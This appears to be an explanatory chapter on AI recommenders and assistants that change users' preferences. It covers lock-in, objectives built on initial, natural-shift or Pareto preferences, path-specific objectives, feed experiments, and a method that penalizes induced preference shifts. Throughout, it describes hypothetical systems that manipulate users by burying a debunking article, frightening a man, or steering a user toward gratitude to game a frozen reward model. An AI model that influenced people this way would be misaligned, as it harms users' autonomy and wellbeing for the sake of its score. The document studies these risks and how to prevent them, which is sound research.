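The same analysis applies to a recommender if we put Bob's preferences in place of the reward function. Suppose Bob begins as a believer, and a debunking article is about to restore his natural state despite the content he sees. The recommender can bury the article at a cost of 20 points. If it scores by Bob's current preferences and anticipates its own change, it expects to stop showing the content once he recovers. The believer rates inaction at −100 and content at 100, so burying the article saves 200 points for every later step. The other two designs have no reason to bury it, but they treat Bob differently afterwards:

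| How the recommender plans | The article | Bob after he recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences, anticipating its own change | Buries it | Does not recover |
| Current preferences, ignoring its own change | Leaves it alone | It stops showing him the content |
| Initial preferences throughout | Leaves it alone | It shows him the content again, and he relapses |

The recommender that ignores its own effect on Bob's preferences does best here. But if some accident turns natural Bob into a believer, it does nothing for natural Bob and serves the believer's preferences from the next step on.

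### Lock-in

Bob's relapse is a case of what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They borrow the term from debates about advanced AI locking in the values of a whole society, and apply it to a single person whom a system keeps in an earlier state. A single step without the content would restore Bob, but the ratings he gave as a believer count against stopping, so the best policy never allows one. If chance restores him anyway, the system shows him the content even though he now rates it at −100. Even a one-step learner trained on his real-time ratings would not have shown it to him at that point.

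A system can lock in a user's initial preferences while appearing to serve the user well. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user named Charlie. Its designer learns a reward model from Charlie's current preferences, then uses it to train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, although he might have come to question them without it.

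In another of their thought experiments, a robot and a person play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players put onions into pots and carry out the finished soups. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much the person enjoys handling onions, and 1 − θ measures how much she enjoys carrying out soups. Each task she performs makes her like it more. Handling an onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and carrying out a soup halves it. She starts at θ = 0. While exploring the kitchen, she notices that she could drop an onion into a pot on her way back, which would improve the team's score. Adding the onion would raise θ to ½, and she might then prefer to work mostly with onions. Onion work has no value under her initial preferences, so a robot trained on them has a reason to block her from adding it.

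### Influence away from the initial preferences

An AI system scored by a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, adapted from a case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. Because his initial preferences favour poetry, the best policy pushes him into it and then keeps encouraging him, even though he himself rates each step −10.

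After 100 such steps, Derek's real-time ratings add up to −1,000. The objective contains only the ambitious Derek's reward function, so replacing −10 with −10,000 wouldn't change the best policy. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that the initial-reward objective can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. The initial-reward objective gives the more attractive result in natural Bob's case, but here real-time reward does, because its best policy leaves Derek alone.

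The intuition fails more directly in an example about drinking water. A man always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units a day, so he drinks one and rates his situation at −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his original preferences, he would rate that at 0, an improvement, but now that he is anxious and wants three units, he rates it at −5. The system changes what he wants because this gets him to drink the amount he originally wanted.

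Everitt and colleagues' analysis helps explain the difference between Derek and the water drinker. They prove that an agent which ignores its own future change has no incentive to influence its reward function, but they assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the world. They also assume that each reward depends only on the state, not on which reward function is in force at the time. Privacy is plausible when the reward function is a few numbers in a computer's memory, though they mention an exception in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. People's preferences are normally not private in this sense, because people change the world by acting on them.

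Carroll and colleagues don't sort their examples in this way, but privacy holds in two of the cases above and fails in the other two:

| Person | What the best policy does to the person's preferences | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting as a believer | Preserves them | Side effect of showing content that his initial self rates highly |
| The cook | Preserves them | Means of keeping her at the tasks she first preferred |
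| Derek | Replaces them | Side effect of making him a poet |
| The water drinker | Replaces them | Means of making him drink more |

Judging outcomes by the user's initial preferences removes one direct incentive to change her preferences, which is to make her rate the outcomes more highly. But a system can still gain by changing her preferences whenever they affect what she does and her initial preferences rate the results. These conditions hold for much of what recommenders and assistants are for, including shopping, exercise, study and work.

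### Why retraining may not release the user

An obvious fix is to ask the user again from time to time. This would help Derek, because the unhappy poet would tell the designer to stop. But if he then gave up poetry and his ambition came back, the next retraining could start the cycle again. Asking again would help Bob much less because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone in lock-in may repeat the preference that keeps him there. Bob, now a believer, will again rate the content at 100.

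Suppose the content fails to hold Bob at one step in twenty, so he spends 5% of his time in his natural state. If the company asks him at a random moment each month, it has a 5% chance each time of finding him in that state, and doing so takes 20 months on average. After that, the system stops influencing him under the new reward model, and he stays in his natural state. Retraining is therefore faster at correcting changes that people regret than changes they endorse, even though the system may have caused both equally. If the system plans past the retraining date and anticipates what the new model will reward, retraining also restores the incentive to bury the debunking article.

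The alternatives are to score outcomes by the preferences the user would have developed without the system, which allows for natural growth, or to use her initial preferences only to penalize plans that score badly by them.

### Binding one's later self

Sometimes people want their earlier preferences to prevail. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that satisfies her more reliably than constant encouragement to eat well. Judging outcomes by her initial preferences would instead reward the assistant for holding her to her plan.

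Alice, however, gave an instruction about her own change of mind, while Charlie never asked anyone to preserve his patterns of thought. The initial-reward objective treats the two cases alike. The reward functions in a DR-MDP rate actions and outcomes but cannot directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such ratings, which would let a designer hold users to their initial preferences if they ask for it and leave other users free to change.

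Parfit draws a related distinction between desires that are conditional on your continuing to have them and desires that are not. You may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if you still want to by then. Once a conditional desire has gone, you can ignore it. By contrast, someone who has spent fifty years trying to save Venice may want the city to survive even if he stops caring about it.

The initial-reward objective counts every recorded preference whether or not the user still has it. A designer could instead ask users which preferences should count only while they last. But the score would then depend again on the user's later state. The system loses one point for each day the water drinker's wish goes unmet. If the wish counts only while he has it, the system can avoid losing those points by talking him out of it.

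Parfit also doubts that unconditional past desires bind us. He writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. The desire then faded, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. If a person's desires counted equally regardless of when he had them, the older Parfit would have a strong reason to write poems even with no wish to. Parfit says most of us would find this hard to believe. His original case is more about lock-in than Derek's is, because a system that recorded his wishes at 24 would still be pressing him to write decades later.

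Parfit thinks people can usually ignore a past desire if they gave it up because they rejected the ideal behind it, unless they regard the change as a corruption. He also considers future values, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man who values risk and spontaneity predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit thinks the man should act on the values he now accepts, and that it would be irrational for him to give equal weight to values he now considers worthless.

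Natural Bob can use this argument to refuse the believer any say over what happens today. But tomorrow the believer can use it against natural Bob, because Parfit gives priority to the values a person holds when he acts. The argument therefore supports planning by current preferences better than planning by initial ones. The exception for corruption doesn't help natural Bob, since the believer thinks he has seen the truth. There is still a case for letting natural Bob make arrangements in advance, as Alice did. But Parfit asks what a person has reason to do, and the answer doesn't settle what a company's system may do to him.

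Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give past desires. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The speaker in the University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being* takes a position closer to Parfit's. H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling a past unconditional desire can contribute to a person's well-being, but the speaker argues that even those who equate well-being with the fulfilment of desires must reject this. If the speaker is right, a system that holds Derek to his old ambition does not benefit him merely by fulfilling it.

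### Frozen reward models for chatbots

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues classed standard language-model training under final reward, and also under myopic reward because each answer earns its own score. In this procedure, developers collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, freeze it, and train the chatbot to score well. This can look like an application of the initial-reward objective, since nothing the chatbot does during training can alter the frozen parameters. Carroll and colleagues thought that objective was a better fit for a plausible form of training over long conversations.

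Even a frozen model matches a user's initial preferences only loosely, because it usually represents a pool of annotators rather than the person who will use the chatbot. It can preserve the pool's average preferences from when they were collected, but it includes a particular user's initial preferences only if someone collected them from that user.

Freezing the reward model's parameters also doesn't freeze its input. Suppose it scores whole conversations and has learned to give higher scores to those that end with a grateful user. The user's last message reflects any change the conversation has made to her preferences, so the changed preferences affect the score. The chatbot then has an incentive to make her grateful, much as it would under real-time or final reward. A similar failure occurred in the MONA loan task, where the model in training learned to steer a frozen decision-maker.

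Liang and colleagues' simulated shop comes closer to the initial-reward objective because it scores each purchase by what the customer wanted before the conversation. But the customer's preferences never change, so the experiment can't be used to test for lock-in. Tasks with automatic checks, such as the MONA coding problems, avoid the issue because their rewards don't depend on any user's preferences.

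When a developer collects new comparisons for the next model, the preferences they reflect may no longer be initial, because many annotators may have used the previous model. A single conversation can change what people believe, as Costello and colleagues found with chatbots instructed to persuade. A reward model fitted to people's preferences after such conversations would include that influence in the baseline, and the next chatbot would be trained to satisfy the influenced preferences.

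## What preferences would have done without the system

People's preferences change for many reasons unrelated to AI. They get bored with a genre, have children, or lose an argument with a friend. A system that scores outcomes by a user's past preferences ignores these changes, while one that scores by current preferences accepts any changes it caused itself. To avoid both faults, a designer needs a baseline, an estimate of how the person's preferences would have changed without the system. The designer can then score outcomes by the baseline preferences, or forbid the system to shift the person's preferences away from them.

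### Candidates for the baseline

| Baseline | What the person gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction policy | Nothing from the system | What she would have used instead, such as a rival service |
| Random recommender | Items drawn at random from the catalogue | How earlier recommenders shaped the catalogue by rewarding some producers |
| Chronological feed | The newest posts from accounts she follows | How earlier recommendations shaped her choice of accounts |

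The inaction policy suits an assistant that can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* therefore uses a random recommender to approximate having no recommender at all. Users' preferences still change under this baseline. In the paper's simulation, they stayed fairly spread out but drifted in the opposite direction to where the trained recommenders pushed them.

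When a system cannot simply do nothing, its designer has to choose a default to treat as inaction, and that choice can decide what counts as influence. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat solid news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to serve it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Under it, clickbait counts as influence because the reader would otherwise have gone on trusting the service. If clickbait were the default instead, she would naturally become disillusioned, and a service that won back her trust with good reporting would be influencing her. They conclude that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

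### Three objectives, tried on Bob

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step under inaction:

maximize the expected value of Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

The inner sum runs over the person's possible states and weights each by its probability if the system did nothing. The system cannot raise its score by changing how the person rates things, because the weights do not depend on the system's actions.

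A stricter objective, constrained real-time reward, maximizes real-time reward but allows only policies that do not influence the person at all.

Their third proposal allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. Let EU(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π when a person in state θ scores the whole run. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ.

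Doing nothing always passes this test. To avoid needless inaction, the ParetoUD objective selects a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores at least as high on every reward function and higher on at least one.

When Bob starts out natural, all three objectives leave him alone. When he starts as a believer, they differ:

| Objective | Best policy for a believer | Effect on Bob |
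|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, baseline computed once | Show content once, then stop | Recovers one step late |
| Natural shifts, baseline restarted at every step | Always show content | Never recovers |
| Constrained real-time reward (two steps or more) | Do nothing | Recovers at once |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Recovers at once |

If the system does nothing, Bob the believer returns to his natural state after one step. The natural-shifts objective therefore scores the first step by the believer's ratings and the rest by natural Bob's. Over three steps, showing the content once scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while never showing it scores −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. Showing the content keeps Bob a believer for one more step, so even this objective gives the system an incentive to influence him.

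Carroll and colleagues report in an appendix that a system never stops showing the content if it replans at every step with a new baseline that starts from Bob's current state, because it treats every step as the first. If an accident converts natural Bob, a system that computed its baseline only once still scores by natural Bob's ratings, so it stops showing the content and he recovers. If the system restarts the baseline after the accident, he stays converted.

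Under ParetoUD, natural Bob has a veto even while Bob is a believer. Each showing of the content lowers the total by 110 when judged by natural Bob's standards, so no policy that ever shows it passes the test. The believer rates the resulting inaction at −100 per step, but this doesn't rule inaction out, because the test compares policies only with inaction.

Using a random recommender as the baseline would change the natural-shifts result. Suppose a fraction q of its catalogue is conspiracy content and its other items affect Bob as inaction does. After the first step, Bob would be a believer with probability q, so showing him the content would score 200q − 100 and doing nothing would score 10 − 110q. Showing the content scores higher if q exceeds about 35%, the same threshold as under decoupled approval. But the catalogue sets this probability, so the system cannot push it past the threshold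 by showing Bob more of the content, whereas under decoupled approval the system's own policy sets it and influence can reinforce itself.

### Where the three objectives fail

The natural-shifts objective can leave out damage that the person really suffers. With news as the default, it scores every step by the trusting reader's ratings, 8 for clickbait and 5 for news. Under this objective, the best policy is constant clickbait, even though the actual reader becomes disillusioned after the first step and her reactions fall to 0. The objective also fails Derek, who without the system would have kept his ambition to be a poet.

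Constrained real-time reward prevents these outcomes, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it permits only inaction. The human state includes beliefs and moods, so the constraint, read strictly, forbids a chatbot from informing or cheering up its user. It can also require a system to keep a bad default. If clickbait counts as inaction, the service has to keep serving it, because switching to news would restore the reader's trust, a change that inaction would not have produced.

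ParetoUD sometimes permits influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and whom the system can persuade to take up either career. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD permits both kinds of persuasion. It doesn't choose between them, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules might divide the gains fairly among a person's possible selves. In Diana's case, the tired Diana's objection is enough to stop the trainer from ever nudging her.

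The water drinker example shows that an unpleasant method can be approved even when all of a person's possible selves must agree. Each of his possible selves would rather he drank more, so ParetoUD lets the system frighten him into it. He then rates his situation lower than before, but the test does not compare ratings from different selves. The reward functions also cannot represent an objection to fear as a method of persuasion. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to judge.

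### Removing a causal path

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues also remove the incentive to change someone's preferences in order to change what she does. The method divides the environment into a robust part S, which the designer is willing to let the system use, and a delicate part Z. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Examples are a user's political beliefs and a market price, which may be illegal to influence on purpose.

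The system then chooses an action as follows:

1. Assume a default action, and a policy for the steps after it.
2. Simulate how Z would develop after the default action.
3. For each candidate action, simulate the rest of the environment while Z keeps the values from step 2.
4. Choose the action with the highest total reward in these simulations.

This cuts every causal path from the action through Z to a reward, so the system has no incentive to control Z, though it can still affect Z by accident.

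Carroll and colleagues group this method with the natural-shifts objective, but the two treat the water drinker differently. A system trained on the natural-shifts objective would frighten him, because he would then actually drink more. In a path-specific simulation that treats his target as delicate, the target stays at two units whatever the system says, so he still drinks one and the system gains nothing by frightening him. The method protects Derek less. His assistant would still push him into poetry, because his new way of life earns the reward and his change of heart is only a side effect.

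Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent barges and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is delicate, so the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there. It therefore expects no reward from barging and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

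To test this, the researchers made the agent act at random on one step in ten. It then sometimes barged by accident and used the opening, and its average return was 1.43. When they subtracted 11 points each time it barged, the average was 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. They regard adapting to accidents as desirable in many cases. But the same flexibility means that a system that accidentally converts Bob goes on to serve him as a believer.

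Their second experiment reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with population-based training and 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may try to win loyalty by serving people well. When the training procedure decided which recommenders to copy, it scored them against one of three estimates of users' interests:

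| Estimate | General idea | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate a trusted default policy | A uniformly random recommender |
| State baseline | Assume a rule for how Z changes by itself | Each user type's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Fixed state | Hold Z constant | Users keep their initial interests |

All three reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues, reduced drift at first but increased it later. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as an imperfect policy baseline. Learners return to the same environments after a number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.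 The environments also diverge between visits.

Interests still drifted under every method, even when recommendations were random. The safety of a path-specific objective therefore depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. In their example of instability, the content that most interests a user also radicalizes her. A recommender optimized only to interest her would then radicalize her, even though it has no incentive to do so.

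The method also needs a good simulator. Experiments alone generally cannot identify the quantities the method uses beyond a single step, because nobody can observe how the rest of the world would respond to one action while a person's beliefs develop as they would have after a different action. Designers have to add assumptions and decide which parts of a person's life are delicate.

### What feed experiments measure

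A platform can test the chronological baseline by giving real users a chronological feed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month test around the 2020 US election, with 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. People assigned to a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. The feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, polarization or other main attitudes.

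Later experiments on X found effects. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to show 1,256 participants more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In ten days, feelings towards the opposing party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment compared two ways of ranking posts, so it shows that ranking can influence people but doesn't estimate how they would feel without a recommender.

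*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on baselines, which assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several current issues and became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

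This asymmetry suggests that turning a recommender off does not reveal what its users would have been like if it had never been on. Guess and colleagues moved people off feeds that had ranked their posts for years, so their result is compatible with earlier, lasting influence. The restarted baseline has the same problem, because a comparison that begins today treats all earlier influence as natural. Averages can also hide influence. If a feed moves half its users to the left and half to the right, the mean can stay the same, but the feed has still influenced them under the definition used here, which compares whole distributions.

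### Natural change and wanted change

Even if a system's designers knew exactly how a person's preferences would develop without it, that development might be bad for the person. Suppose Bob's brother is going to turn Bob into a permanent conspiracy theorist next week. Under the natural-shifts objective, the system would from then on be scored by the ratings Bob would give as a believer, so it would show him conspiracy content. Under the constrained objective, it would not be allowed to help him resist his brother's influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that neither objective aims to help people improve on their natural development. This is a serious drawback for tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

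*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* makes a more modest claim for the baseline. It treats natural preference shifts as one set of shifts that designers can somewhat trust, and flags large departures from them for investigation. The paper acknowledges that this will penalize some harmless policies. This seems to me a reasonable warning system, but it doesn't settle which departures are wrong.

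Measured behaviour may not show how preferences would have changed without the system. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, point out that observers struggle to distinguish three explanations for the success of a system that repeatedly learns from its users. The system may have learned what users like, the users may have changed or learned something themselves, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. A reliable baseline would help to separate the last explanation from the other two. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe changed preferences as an externality of systems that change behaviour, and call for a research field devoted to preference change.

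Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to Preference Manipulation in Recommender Systems Require Knowledge of Meta-Preferences* (2022) that a system cannot avoid manipulating people unless it takes account of their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Two people might both watch far more running videos than they would have with a chronological feed. One had hoped to become a keen runner and is grateful for the push, while the other wanted to spend less time on videos and resents it. The measured shift is the same for both, so no comparison with a baseline can show which influence was welcome. A person can also object to their preferences staying the same, like a smoker who wishes to lose the craving for cigarettes.

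If the DR-MDP let natural Bob assign a penalty k to becoming a believer, real-time reward would favour converting him only when 100H − 200 − k is greater than 10H. A penalty of 1,000 raises the shortest horizon H at which conversion is favoured from 3 steps to 14. A long enough horizon outweighs any fixed penalty, so a meta-preference against conversion protects Bob reliably only if the designer treats it as a veto.

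Meta-preferences can change along with the preferences they concern. Once Bob is a believer, he may be glad that he changed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a nudge is acceptable only if the person approves of it both before and after, and Carroll and colleagues regard unambiguous desirability as a generalization of this test. The test protects natural Bob, who would object beforehand, but it also rules out the trainer's nudges to get Diana off the couch, because she welcomes them only after one has worked.

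## Estimating preference shifts and penalizing them

To apply any of the objectives tried on Bob, a real platform would have to estimate people's preferences, and how they change, from its logs of what it showed them and what they picked. Two years before the DR-MDP paper, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a method that starts from such logs, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The method forecasts, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. It then trains the recommender while penalizing changes that the designer has not marked as safe.

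### From picks to preferences

The method represents a user's preferences at step t by a vector uₜ and every item by a vector x of the same length. The value she gets from an item, which the paper calls "engagement", is the dot product x · uₜ. It is large when the two vectors point the same way. At each step the recommender shows her a list of items, called a slate, and she picks one.

The platform sees slates and picks but never uₜ. To connect them, the method needs a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's current preferences to her choices. The researchers use a standard rule from economics, the conditional logit:

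P(she picks x) is proportional to (share of x in the slate) · exp(β x · uₜ)

The number β sets how reliably she picks what she values most. Suppose half the slate is political clips, worth 1 to her, and the other half is cookery videos, worth 0. She picks politics 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes in the slates and the user's picks through step t and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences, uₜ₊₁. The choice model turns this distribution into predicted probabilities for her next pick, and training adjusts the network based on what she actually picked. The training data doesn't include users' preferences, so the network learns whichever distributions best predict the picks. Since preferences in the logs shifted as users saw more slates, it also has to learn how slates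 shift them.

Without the choice model, the network could still predict clicks, but no part of it would represent preferences. Even with the choice model, different beliefs about a user can predict the same choices, so it may be impossible to tell from the logs which belief is right. The researchers say this was not a problem in their experiments, where they restricted the beliefs to distributions with a few smooth peaks. They also point out that earlier simulations of preference change assumed full knowledge of how preferences evolve, which is a stronger assumption than a rule for how users choose.

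### Simulating a recommender that nobody has deployed

Once trained, the network can stand in for the user:

1. Give it her logged slates and picks.
2. Take its belief about her next preferences.
3. Get a slate from the new recommender.
4. Draw a simulated pick, using the belief and the choice model.
5. Add the slate and the pick to her history as if they had happened, and return to step 2.

Averaging over many such runs gives a forecast of her preferences at any later step. The quality of the logs limits the forecast's accuracy. If the new recommender shows sequences unlike anything a previous one showed, the network has to extrapolate.

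Like a restarted baseline, this forecast begins with the user as she is today. The penalty requires a harder estimate, of what her preferences would be by now if she had used a different recommender from the beginning. The researchers make this estimate in two stages. One network infers her initial preferences from her behaviour, then another starts from those preferences and simulates her under the alternative recommender. This loses some information, because the first network recovers only her initial preferences and not the rest of her initial state, such as what she expected the feed to contain.

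### The distance and the penalized objective

The method compares the preferences a policy π produces with preferences that the designer is prepared to trust, which the paper calls safe shifts. The distance between them is

D(π, safe) = expected value of Σₜ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ),

where xₜ is the item she picks under π, uₜ is what she has come to prefer under π, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what she would prefer under the safe shift. D therefore measures how much more she values her picks than her safe self would have valued the same picks. The paper uses two kinds of safe shift. One keeps her initial preferences u₀ throughout, and the other follows the natural shift, approximated by a random recommender.

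Write C, I and N for the expected total value of her picks when her current, initial and natural-shift preferences do the scoring. The two distances are then C − I and C − N. Subtracting them from engagement with weights ν₁ and ν₂ gives

C − ν₁(C − I) − ν₂(C − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)C + ν₁I + ν₂N.

As long as ν₁ + ν₂ is below 1, dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ leaves the best policy unchanged, and the objective becomes

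C + w₁I + w₂N, with w₁ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and w₂ = ν₂/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂).

So the penalty on shifts turns into a reward for picks that two other versions of the user would also have liked. (The paper's pseudocode adds the distance where the formula subtracts it, evidently a misprint.)

In the experiments, all three terms have weight 1, which corresponds to subtracting a third of each distance. Because dot products add up, the objective is then the expected total of xₜ · (uₜ + u₀ + uₜʳⁿᵈ), where uₜʳⁿᵈ is the natural-shift preference. The system in effect serves a person whose preferences are the sum of the three. The user's current preferences get a third of the weight, even if the system shaped them. If ν₁ + ν₂ reached 1, her current preferences would drop out of the objective, and above 1 the system would score higher by leading her to items she currently dislikes.

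Suppose a viewer's tastes have two dimensions, cooking and politics. She started at (1, 0), interested only in cooking. After some weeks with the recommender she is at (0, 1), interested only in politics, whereas random recommendations would have brought her to (0.8, 0.6). The table scores three videos she might watch next:

| Video | Current preferences (0, 1) | Initial preferences (1, 0) | Natural-shift preferences (0.8, 0.6) | Sum |
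|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Political clip (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Food policy (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 2.36 |

The political clip ranks first on engagement alone but last under the penalized objective. The first form of the objective gives the same result. The clip scores 1 before penalties, and its distances are 1 from her initial preferences and 0.4 from her natural ones. With each distance weighted by a third, its final score is 1 − 0.33 − 0.13 = 0.53, a third of 1.6. The film about food policy ranks first under the penalized objective because all three versions of her like it fairly well.

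### Bob under equal weights

The same objective can be applied to Bob, whose ratings are not dot products, if his current, initial and natural-shift selves each score every step. With inaction as the baseline and Bob starting out natural, all three selves agree at first, so leaving him alone earns 3 × 10 = 30 per step and the first showing loses 300. Each later showing earns 100 from his current self, now a believer, but loses 100 from each of the other two, for a net loss of 100. The system therefore leaves him alone at every horizon.

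Smaller weights would not protect him. If the initial and natural-shift terms have a combined weight w, each later showing scores 100 − 100w and each step of inaction scores 10 + 10w. Over a long run, showing the content scores higher whenever w is below 9/11, or about 0.82. The system will therefore still influence preferences when the predicted engagement is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

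If Bob starts out as a believer, weighting the three sets of preferences equally keeps him one. From the second step on, natural-shift Bob objects to the content, but current Bob and initial Bob both want it, so showing it earns 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. If the system stopped showing it and he recovered, inaction would earn only 10 − 100 + 10 = −80. The natural-shifts objective alone would have released him one step late, but adding his initial preferences locks him in again.

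### The simulated users

The researchers simulated users so that they could check their estimates against true preferences, which aren't available for real users. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item's content. Users' preferences start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. At each step, a user moves towards preferences that would make her expected feed more satisfying, though she gives nine tenths of the weight to how her existing preferences would rate that feed. She also expects future slates to exaggerate whatever was most common in the last one. The researchers adapted these rules from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues in which people partly choose their own preferences.

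The researchers gave the recommender a reason to manipulate users by letting β vary around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Users near a peak more reliably choose the content they value, so content that matches their preferences gets more engagement. The two peaks therefore act as attractor points, and the recommender gets the most engagement from users near 270°.

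The logs consist of 10,000 runs of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training the user model and 2,500 for testing it. In half the runs, the old recommender showed slates concentrated on one kind of content, and in the other half it showed the full range four times in five. The researchers then used PPO to train new recommenders, which chose among six slate distributions, each centred on a different direction. The myopic versions had a discount factor of 0 and the far-sighted ones 0.99. Training took less than half an hour on a laptop.

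Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences away from their initial ones and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree, but as a side effect, since its training did not reward it for changing preferences.

### Results with exact knowledge of the users

In the first comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them with exact knowledge of how those users change. Each figure is a total per run, averaged over 1,000 runs, with a standard error below 0.1. "RL" marks the far-sighted versions.

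| Whose preferences score the picks | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized RL recommender earned the most engagement, but its users were choosing items that they would have been indifferent to under their initial preferences and disliked under their natural ones. With the penalty, users' choices scored much higher under both sets of preferences, but engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this a slight expense, though few companies would consider it slight. For a company that would otherwise have run the myopic recommender, the loss is about 8%.

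The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum in the last row, so a higher value shows that the optimization worked but is not independent evidence that the shifts were more acceptable. For that evidence, the researchers rely on plots of how preferences moved, in which the penalized RL recommender kept users closer to their initial and natural-shift preferences.

The penalized myopic recommender did better than the plain one on every row, including current engagement, the plain one's only objective. This is possible because a myopic system does not optimize the total over a run, so a different greedy rule can produce a higher total. The researchers describe the penalized myopic behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

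The table also shows that D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For unpenalized RL, D is 7.57 from the initial preferences and 8.58 from the natural ones. For penalized RL, the values are −0.93 and 0.71. The negative value means that users' picks suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, which improves the system's score under the objective. A squared distance would have penalized any difference between the two preference vectors, regardless of which preferences the picks suited better.

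### Results with a learned model of the users

A company would not know its users exactly, and in most cases it would not be allowed to train an unsafe recommender on them. The researchers therefore also trained RL recommenders inside the learned user model. They scored all four recommenders twice, once against the true simulated users and once with the learned model's estimates.

| Score | Trained on true users, no penalty | Trained on true users, penalized | Trained in the model, no penalty | Trained in the model, penalized |
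|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: current | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| True: initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| True: natural shift | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| True sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Estimated: current | 5.58 | 5.42 | 6.49 | 5.78 |
| Estimated: initial | 1.28 | 5.57 | −0.80 | 4.94 |
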